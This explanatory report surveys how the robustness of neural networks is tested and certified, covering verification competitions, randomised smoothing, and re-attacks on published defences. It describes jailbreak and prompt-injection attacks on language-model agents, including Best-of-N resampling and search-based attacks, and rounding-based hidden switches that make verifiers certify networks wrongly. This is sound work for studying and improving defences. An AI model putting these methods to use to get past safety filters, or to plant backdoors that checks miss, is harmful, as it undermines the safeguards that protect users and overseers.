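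### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition compares the verification programs on shared problems and equally priced hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and tightens the bounds by adjusting their slopes with gradient ascent. It settled 3,164 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck settled nearly as many, 3,108. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote most of the code.

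The problems give an idea of the sizes involved:

| Network | Size | What may vary | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | Ranges of flight conditions | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers, 3 attention heads | Every pixel value, by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds |
| Sentence filter | 128 hidden units | Boxes around encoded sentences | 20 seconds |

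The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but in some of its problems the attacker may alter only one pixel. Parameter counts can therefore be a misleading guide to which networks can be verified, because a small change to one pixel may leave most neurons' signs settled, while a larger change to every pixel can leave too many undecided. The competition's transformers are much shallower and narrower than usual, and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

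Time limits can even affect which network looks better. Ladner and colleagues described six image classifiers whose designers had trained them specifically to be easy to certify. Running α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 problems still left 2,994 undecided, which amounts to about 35 days of computing with no answer. Two of the six classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and allow changes of up to 2/255:

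| Network | Certified | Undecided | Robust accuracy if all the undecided are robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wide network's. The wide network might still be more robust, and only a better verifier or a successful attack can settle the question.

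The verifiers also have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a right one. α,β-CROWN had one result that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample, but NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94. The organisers know the answers to some problems in advance, including ones with planted counterexamples that gradient attacks struggle to find. They would eventually like every tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program could check them.

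### Certificates from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), used a method called randomised smoothing, which doesn't require looking inside the network. It turns any classifier into a new one that adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the original classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. An attacker who moves the input a short distance barely changes the collection of noisy copies, and so can't much change how often each answer comes up.

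Suppose the original classifier gives the leading answer on a share $p$ of the noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. No alteration shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can then change the smoothed classifier's answer. Length here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left.

The formula comes from asking what the worst possible original classifier would look like. When the attacker shifts the input by a distance $r$, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The shift does the most damage if a flat boundary separates the leading answer from the rest and the attacker moves straight towards it. A share $p$ of the cloud starts on the safe side, so the boundary must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away. After the shift, the share left on the safe side is

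$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half until $r$ reaches $R$. This version of the bound assumes that every noisy copy without the leading answer votes for the same rival. If the votes split among several rivals, the true safe distance may be larger.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$, so $R\approx0.64$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to this radius could change one value by 0.64, or change all 3,072 values of a small colour image by about 3/255 each.

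No one can calculate $p$ exactly for a real network. The defender has to estimate it by sampling, and this is how the defender's budget gets into the guarantee. Suppose the defender runs 100,000 noisy copies and they all get the same answer. The true share could still be slightly below 100%. At 99.9% confidence, it is at least

$$p=0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx0.99993,$$

and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99993)\approx3.8$. Even with a unanimous vote, the certified radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 when $\sigma$ is 0.5. A million unanimous samples would raise the cap only to about $4.35\sigma$, and doubling the original cap would take roughly 500 trillion. The defender can instead add more noise, but the noise eventually hides whatever is in the picture.

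The certificate is also only statistical. At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance that an unlucky sample makes the certified radius too large. Even an attacker with unlimited time can't find a successful attack inside a correctly certified radius, but a defender who issues a thousand certificates should expect up to one, on average, to be wrong.

The certified share falls as the radius grows. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) compared several smoothing methods on handwritten digits. DRT, one of the best earlier methods, certified 98% of digits at a radius of 0.5, 93% at 1 and 48% at 2. The paper's own method, which adds more noise in some directions than in others, certified 95% at 2, but it used a measure of size that matches the ordinary radius only when the noise is equal in all directions, so the 95% and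 48% figures cover different sets of attacks.

Smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works on models far too large for branch and bound, including classifiers for full-sized ImageNet photographs. Some of the strongest ImageNet results come from pipelines that include a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a different method that outperformed every compared approach on ImageNet except the diffusion pipelines, and ran 9 to 12 times faster than those pipelines.

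### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

A tester with a limited budget would most like to know how much further an unlimited attacker could get. Running a verifier and an attack on the same network gives a direct answer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, did this for pairs of networks with the same design. They trained one of each pair on adversarial examples in the usual way, then used it as a teacher for the other, which they also trained to have tight interval bounds. TinyImageNet, the third task below, has 200 classes:

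| Task and ε | Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

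For the CIFAR-10 student at 8/255, the two bounds nearly meet, so a better attack could fool the network on at most another 0.85% of the test images, however long it ran. For the teacher, we know only that its robust accuracy is below 42%. The "about 0%" is rough, because Melis and colleagues tried only ten images for each teacher, at up to 1,000 seconds each, and certified none. Ten failures are consistent with up to about 26% of images being certifiable.

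The guarantee comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, and at 8/255 the student scores nearly 20 percentage points below its teacher. Someone who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the teacher, even without a proof.

Lipschitz networks, which have a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change, narrow the difference a little. If no class score can change by more than the largest change to a pixel, an attacker limited to $\varepsilon$ can reduce the top class's lead by at most $2\varepsilon$. Any input with a larger lead is therefore certified without a search. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls these methods the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and one of them, SortNet, certifies 40.39% there.

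The best accuracy figures under attack are much higher. RobustBench ranks networks mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and in 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network that kept about 74% accuracy under that attack at 8/255, 34 points above SortNet's certified figure. Some of the difference surely reflects a better network, and some may reflect attacks that nobody has found. Measuring how much each contributes would require a verifier that works on networks of that size.

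Certified accuracy has improved far more at ε = 2/255 than at 8/255. At 2/255, a 2018 method that trains with interval bounds alone gives 55.99% even with careful tuning, while the standard-width network in the 2026 competition reached 66.04%. At 8/255, the 2018 method gives 35.28%, and the student network improved on that by about half a point.

### Inputs that nobody has certified yet

Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs to attacks wherever proofs were feasible. But they objected that a proof covers only particular inputs, and so concluded that a certified network isn't provably secure in the way a cryptographic algorithm can be.

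A system can meet this objection by certifying each input as it arrives, as the defence that Marro and Lombardi proposed does. Suppose the system receives an image and proves that nothing within distance ε of it would get a different answer. If an attacker produced that image by altering an original by no more than ε, the original must lie inside the certified region, so it would have got the same answer too. The attack has changed nothing. (The answer may still be wrong, but then it was wrong before the attack.)

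The system still needs a policy for images it can't certify, and refusing them could turn away a large share of honest users. It also needs time to certify each image. With smoothing, a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second would take 100 seconds to classify 100,000 noisy copies of a single image. That might be fine for screening uploaded files, but it's too slow for a car approaching a junction.

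If a network has only a few input variables, a proof can cover future inputs. The aircraft networks in the competition have five, describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and the verifiers check whole ranges of these values. Another set of problems requires a proof over the entire state space of a control system with two to six dimensions. A photograph has thousands of dimensions, and nobody has a formal description of the set of all pictures of stop signs.

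### Attacks outside the attack set

A certificate at ε = 2/255 doesn't cover an attacker who changes a pixel by 3/255 or rotates the picture. Carlini and colleagues called limits of this kind a poor match for real threats, but argued that a model that fails even under these limits would almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. Failing such a test is therefore much stronger evidence about attackers who use stickers or change the camera angle than passing it is, even with a proof.

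Some researchers have tried to certify more natural changes. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, the verifier has to show that a robot indoors still recognises an object when its camera shifts or turns slightly. The examples given are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Another set covers distorted handwriting by attaching a second network that generates the distortions, so any proof covers only the distortions this network can produce. In both cases the attacker in the proof has unlimited time, but can make a smaller range of changes than a person with an unsteady hand.

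### When the hardware rounds differently

Most proofs concern an idealised network that uses exact numbers, but real hardware rounds. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 0, whereas 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters, since $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ gives 1 at either precision.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built sums like these into single neurons and used them as hidden switches. They added a switch to a digit classifier that changed its answers in 32-bit arithmetic, where its accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 98.11% in 64-bit. They also made the reverse version. They tested eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations, each on a network whose switch would activate at a precision other than the verifier's. Every configuration certified images that the deployed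 network would get wrong.

Other switches depended on the order of additions, which varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. With one popular library running on a graphics processor, a network scored 98.11% on batches of ten images and 0.11% on single images. All the verifiers detected that switch. Six of the ten configurations missed a subtler one, and none detected the hardest one to detect, although it didn't activate in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tested.

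To exploit this, an attacker has to build or modify the network, which a threat model limited to altered inputs rules out. A company that buys a network together with its certificate faces more risk than one that trains its own. Rounding can also cause problems in networks that nobody has tampered with. Szász and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which reordering the additions was enough to produce adversarial inputs. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues attacked a verifier by exploiting rounding errors in its optimiser, and Jia and Rinard exploited differences in precision between the verifier and the deployed network.

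The competition organisers have dealt with a milder form of this problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that slightly broke a problem's limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted set. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't be used to penalise another tool's proof.

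The most direct repair is to verify the network as it will actually run. Interval bounds remain valid if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed system. This requires hardware and software that always calculate in the same order. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural-network calculations performed by others, notes that such systems are slower and take more engineering effort. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, where designers can strictly bound the rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for Lipschitz certificates. Szász and colleagues doubted that any verifier could efficiently cover every possible environment, so a certificate should probably name the hardware and software it applies to.

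### Certificates for language models

A small enough change to an image obviously preserves its meaning. Text has no equivalent of ε, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing. Anyone who wants to certify a language model must first choose an attack set, and the choices so far have been narrow.

Casadio and colleagues certified a small classifier that runs alongside a language model. Their safeNLP problems, part of the 2026 competition, include one in which the classifier must recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The designers took each such question, generated misspellings and paraphrases of it, and used an existing language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points, and the verifier tries to prove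 that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers infinitely many points, but a new paraphrase may land outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the larger model that turns sentences into numbers.

Kumar and colleagues, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), certified a defence against an attacker who adds up to $d$ tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. The defence removes up to $d$ tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and runs the filter on all $d+1$ versions, including the full prompt. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of those versions is the original harmful request, so if the filter catches that request, no suffix of up to $d$ tokens can hide it, however long the attacker spent choosing the suffix.

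The argument is simple and holds for any filter, but it requires more checks as the attack set grows. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the defender has to try every combination of deletions. A 100-token prompt with up to three inserted tokens needs more than 166,000 checks. Extra checks also give the filter more chances to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. The certificate does not cover an attacker who rewrites the request from scratch, because that attack is outside the attack set.

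*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted randomised smoothing to text by replacing tokens at random. The method could certify against suffixes averaging 6.41 tokens, or against changes to an average of 2.02 tokens. The prompts that Wolf and colleagues used to undo a chat model's training were about three sentences long, well beyond both limits.

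Bound propagation still has to scale to large language models, which have dozens of layers, while the transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed ZonoGPT, a way to represent sets of possible values, intended for large GPT models. Even if a method scaled that far, somebody would still have to specify which prompts it should cover and exactly which outputs count as harmful.

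### Proofs for ordinary software

Proofs have recently advanced much faster for conventional programs. Developers often look for crashes by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing has the same weakness as an attack on a classifier, because a week without a crash doesn't show that no input causes one. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, replaced such tests with proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The project also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

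EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for each entry point, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Even an attacker with unlimited time would find no such failure among them, but the proofs don't cover an attacker who can submit a larger file.

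Software has an advantage here because "does not crash" has an exact meaning for every possible input. A proof for a library can therefore cover inputs nobody has thought of, whereas an image certificate usually starts from a particular photograph with a known label. Freedom from crashes is a modest goal, though, because a program can run without memory errors and still calculate the wrong result.

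Like certificates for neural networks, these proofs depend on assumptions about the machine. Claude's proofs use a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a processor design much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reported a proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux. That proof is about the compiled program rather than its source code, so it doesn't rely on a bug-free compiler.

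Anything a proof assumes can still fail. According to kirancodes.me, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and proved it correct in the proof language Lean. A later fuzzing campaign, described in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), found no memory errors in the application's own code in 105 million runs, but it found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run.

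## What happened when published defences were attacked again

The designers of a defence usually measure its robustness themselves. If somebody else later attacks the same defence with the same attack set, the study is much like a controlled experiment in which only the attacker changes. The control is imperfect because the new attacker usually puts in more effort and also adapts the attack to the defence. Most studies report only the combined effect of these two changes, but in a few cases the attackers recorded the effect of each.

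### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017, most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and researchers had begun trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They began with a strong existing attack that ignored the detector, then designed attacks to fool the classifier and the detector together. The new attacks got past all ten detectors, five of which added no robustness.

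A detector by Metzen and colleagues monitored the inner layers of an image classifier and caught 99% of the adversarial examples that simple attacks produced. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, while also flagging 28% of ordinary images. The attack designed to evade the detector succeeded every time. It changed the images about a third more than it would have needed to without the detector, but the changes were still invisible to people.

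Another detector classified each image 30 times while randomly switching off parts of the network, and rejected the image if the answers varied too much. The first attack designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. A tester who stopped there might have published this as a success for the defence. Carlini and Wagner then found that gradient descent could not make progress on their chosen objective. With a new objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. They still considered this the only detector they had not completely broken, because it forced the attacker to change small colour photographs about five times as much.

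### How a weak search looks like a strong defence

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, or slope, of the model's error. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them.

Suppose an attacker may raise a single input $x$ from 0 to at most 0.5, and the correct class leads its rival by $1-4x$. The slope is −4, so the attacker keeps raising $x$, and beyond 0.25 the model gives the wrong answer. Now suppose the designer rounds $x$ to the nearest tenth before classifying it. The lead then falls in steps, from 1 to 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and so on. Each step is flat, so the slope at $x=0$ is zero and the attack never changes $x$. The tester reports that the defence held, although $x=0.5$ still fools the model.

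An attacker who notices the rounding can ignore it when calculating the slope but keep it when checking the model's answer. The slope is then −4 again, and the attack works.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described this case and two others. If a defence adds randomness, each gradient reflects only one random draw, so the attacker averages the gradients over many draws. If a defence passes the input through a long loop of calculations, the gradient can become too small or too large to use, and the attacker has to find a way around the loop.

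"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed that the defences withstood attackers with full access to the model, but offered no proofs. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. One of the six randomly resized each image and padded its edges. Its designers' strongest attack had left an accuracy of 32.8%, and they had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over those choices cut the accuracy to zero.

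Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

- an attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many;
- an attacker who can't see inside the model does better than one who can;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- raising ε doesn't raise the success rate;
- an attack with no limit on ε still fails on some inputs.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, had a reported accuracy of 80% against an attacker with full access. Adversarial examples copied from a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, so an attacker with less access did better.

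A failed attack is especially easy to recognise when ε is very large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square. The classifier must then give every picture the same answer, so its accuracy with ten equally common classes is 10%. Yet the designers of a defence based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at that limit. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that the designers had cited the accuracy curve containing this result as evidence that their gradients were sound. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which tests classifiers for voting systems, describes a similar failure in which one attack left a network with 16% accuracy even though the attack could change every pixel by any amount.

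Some masking is harder to spot. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes severe masking in fully smooth networks, which have no rounding or compression to make a tester suspicious. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes ways to measure the degree of masking, whereas most earlier tests gave only a yes or no. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) repeats a warning that testing at a single ε can make a failed attack look like real robustness, and notes that public leaderboards still rank defences that way.

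### Thirteen defences with better tests

Designers did respond to these studies. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences that came with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They took 13 defences from leading conferences and still managed to get around every one. The table shows some of the results from 2018 and 2020:

| Defence | Re-attacked in | Claimed accuracy under attack | Re-measured |
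|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

Adversarial training means training a model to classify adversarial examples correctly. On its own it gave about 47% accuracy in the 2018 study, and adding thermometer encoding lowered that. Adding k-Winners-Take-All, which deliberately scrambles the gradient, also made adversarial training less accurate. This is probably because masking the gradient also weakened the attack used in training, so the model learned to resist only weak attacks. Mixup inference barely changed accuracy from the 42.5% that the same model scored without it.

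The k-Winners-Take-All result took much more computation. The designers had run their attacks for 20 to 40 steps. The new attack ran for 100 steps and averaged 20,000 gradients at each, or two million gradients for a single small image. That is far more than most testers would think of trying, but far less than the work needed to break a cipher.

For a defence called Ensemble Diversity, Tramèr and colleagues recorded the accuracy after each change to the attack:

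| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Designers' own attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different type of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several repeats of that attack | 0% |

The largest drop came from a change that needed no extra computation. Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, so a tester who added steps until the result settled would have stopped at 10%, when the true figure was zero. A flat curve therefore shows that running the same attack for longer won't lower the figure, but a different attack still might.

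### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues did the same for language models. The 12 defences they attacked included prompts that remind the model of its real task, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks that an attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Evaluations in this field usually replay a fixed list of known attacks, or run a standard attack without adapting it to the defence.

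The new attacks were of four kinds. The first followed gradients. The second used reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from its scores which prompts work. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries in each scenario. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. No defence faced all four, because Nasr and colleagues picked the attacks they thought most likely to work for each defence.

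The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences. Meta SecAlign is a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents handle tasks such as office work and travel, but the search reached 96%. PIGuard, a filter, did better than most, but the search succeeded against it 71% of the time.

For MELON, one of the defences with a secret check, the study measured the effect of the attacker's knowledge separately from that of effort. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and looks for suspicious behaviour. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know MELON was there, and 95% when the attacker had its full description.

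The results also depended on the model behind the defence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the table includes the median number of queries before the first success and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed:

| Defence | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
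| PromptGuard (filter) | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| MELON (secret check) | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |

Nasr and colleagues wrote that prompt-based defences made models no more robust than having no defence. That fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Chance in the choice of the 80 test scenarios would not readily explain a gap of 28 points, although the search itself varied a lot between runs. The researchers expected that a bigger budget, such as several searches in parallel, would break GPT-5 Mini too, and they may well be right, but they didn't test this.

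As a group, people did better than the search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. But this compares a single run of the search with up to several hundred people. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

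The collective score of 100% also doesn't show how often individual attempts failed. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the defence, but only 0.4% with it. MELON is broken by a worst-case standard, but it might still be useful against a few casual attackers. Nasr and colleagues thought filters could usefully stop unsophisticated attacks.

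They still didn't count a defence as robust if it could be broken with a day of computation on a cluster of graphics processors, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much computation it took to break. Athalye and colleagues had argued in 2018 that one defence is no more robust than another just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

This is a good reason to reject the claim that such a defence is secure, but the delay may still be useful. PIGuard raised the median number of queries in successful searches from 13 to 46 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which understates the slowdown because it excludes scenarios where the search never succeeded. A few dozen extra queries hardly matter for an attack that others can reuse, but they matter more if every target needs a new search or if the service blocks users after a few suspicious requests.

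### When the attackers make mistakes

A re-attack can also be wrong. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that processes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Another group soon reported that an adaptive attack had cut its accuracy to nearly zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that this attack had changed the images by more than the permitted amount.

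The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round's output was supposed to stay within 8/255 of the original image. The code mistakenly measured each change from the previous round's output instead. The total change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255, which is 20 times the limit and more than enough to turn any image solid grey. The attackers promptly acknowledged the error.

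The mistake didn't show that the defence was robust, because an invalid attack leaves the question open. In the corrected version, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, stayed within the limit. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack had left the defence with 62% accuracy. An ordinary gradient attack with 500 steps cut that to 54%. Replacing the defence's unusual voting rule with a simple average during the search brought it to 33%, and averaging over the defence's randomness and further tuning brought it to 11%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. (These figures come from only 100 images per dataset, so they could be several points out.)

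Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a properly limited attack. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Fort used a stronger version of the model and called the figure preliminary. Fort, who co-invented the defence, also objected that some successful attacks may change what people see in the picture. A lecture audience shown two successfully attacked pictures and a short list of possible labels mostly agreed with the model's new answers, for example that a house was now a road. If a permitted change really alters what people see, the flaw is in the set of permitted changes, not in the model. Two pictures are too few to tell how often this happens.

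Zhang and colleagues recommended saving the finished adversarial examples and checking them with a separate program, which would have caught the error. They also ran a test for the opposite mistake, an attack that is too weak. The test retrains the last layer of the classifier so that every input has an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack finds it. The defence's original evaluation passed only 60% of the time. A tester on a small budget can use this test to show that a search is inadequate, but an attack that passes on the altered model may still fail on the real one.

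Judging whether an attack on a language model worked can also be unreliable. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, because language models tend to copy repeated text. The higher score did not measure the strength of the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand, and used human judges for disputed entries in the competition.

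As a safeguard, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all 13 defences before publishing. The designers of 12 agreed that the attack worked, and the remaining team never replied.

### Which defences get attacked again

Tramèr and colleagues succeeded in attacking all 13 defences they chose, but they did not choose them at random. They picked peer-reviewed defences that illustrated different ideas, and dropped any that they expected to fail in the same way as another. They did report every defence they had chosen, whatever the result. Even with a random sample, 13 successes out of 13 would be compatible with about a fifth of such defences holding up.

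The earlier studies relied less on judgement to choose which defences to attack. Carlini and Wagner selected the first detection papers to appear, and Athalye and colleagues took every defence at one conference that met their criteria. But those criteria excluded two defences with proofs, so the record mostly covers defences without proofs.

Nasr and colleagues' 12 out of 12 also excludes the type of defence most likely to have survived. Defences of this type, such as CaMeL, make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, so that a planted instruction can't change what the agent does next. The attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios, so testing them there would have shown little. The researchers added that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

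Unsuccessful re-attacks are probably harder to publish, too, which would make defences look weaker than they are. On the other hand, many defences have never faced an expert. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all five re-attack studies discussed here, from 2017 to 2025, so they partly measure what a few unusually skilled people can do. These people may matter less as AI agents begin to write attack algorithms.

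### The figures that remain

When a valid re-attack lowers a defence's reported robust accuracy, the original claim was too high by at least the difference. The claim for k-Winners-Take-All was too high by almost 50 percentage points, and later attacks can't widen that gap much because the accuracy is already close to zero. The claim for asymmetrical adversarial training was too high by at least 18 points, and the remaining 37% is still only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

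Two of the nine defences from 2018 kept roughly the accuracy their designers had claimed, though a stronger attack could still lower it. One was adversarial training, whose designers had already run all the checks for masked gradients. The other was a variant of adversarial training whose designers had claimed only 16% accuracy.

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any attack would reduce the accuracy of asymmetrical adversarial training far below 37%, because both the defence and their attack were simple, and doubling the number of steps and restarting ten times had lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defence also produced changes to inputs that people could interpret, as other robust models had done. Four years later, the multi-resolution defence also produced interpretable changes, but its accuracy fell to 11% under attack. Zhang and colleagues, who again included Tramèr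 and Carlini, wrote that interpretability is not a trustworthy sign of robustness.

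## How success grows with the attacker's budget and methods

A tester can't search forever, but can measure how an attack's success rate changes as the search gets longer. Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting the success rate against the number of steps, and adding steps until the curve levels off. A quicker check is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises. Carlini and colleagues also wrote that on standard photograph datasets with changes of up to 8/255, gradient attacks generally level off within 100 or 1,000 steps. But some gradient attacks have needed a million steps, and attacks that use only the model's outputs can need more than 100,000 queries.

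The check covers only one attack at a time, so it would have missed the different attack that finally broke Ensemble Diversity. It also works best for attacks that make gradual progress, but many attacks on language models consist of separate random attempts that each succeed or fail. If successes are rare enough, the curve can look flat long before the attack reaches its full success rate. Researchers have therefore fitted formulas to the results of short tests to predict how success would grow with more attempts.

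### Trying the same request many times

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request nine times may answer it the tenth. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes random surface changes to a harmful request and resends it until the model complies or the attacker has made N attempts. Hughes and colleagues found no significant link between the changes that worked and the content of the request, so the attacker seems to learn very little from a failed attempt about what to try next.

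Success still grew in a regular way. If ASR@N is the share of requests that yield within N attempts, the results roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N)\approx a\,N^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the attack, the model and the judge (usually another language model) that decides whether an answer is harmful. Once the attack has succeeded on most requests, the left side is roughly the share of requests on which it has not yet succeeded. With $b=0.4$, making ten times as many attempts would divide that share by about 2.5.

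Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar law from the differences between requests. A request that yields with probability $\theta$ on each attempt survives N independent attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$, which shrinks exponentially. But the easy requests yield early and leave the hard ones behind, so the share still holding out falls more slowly:

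$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta)^N\right]$$

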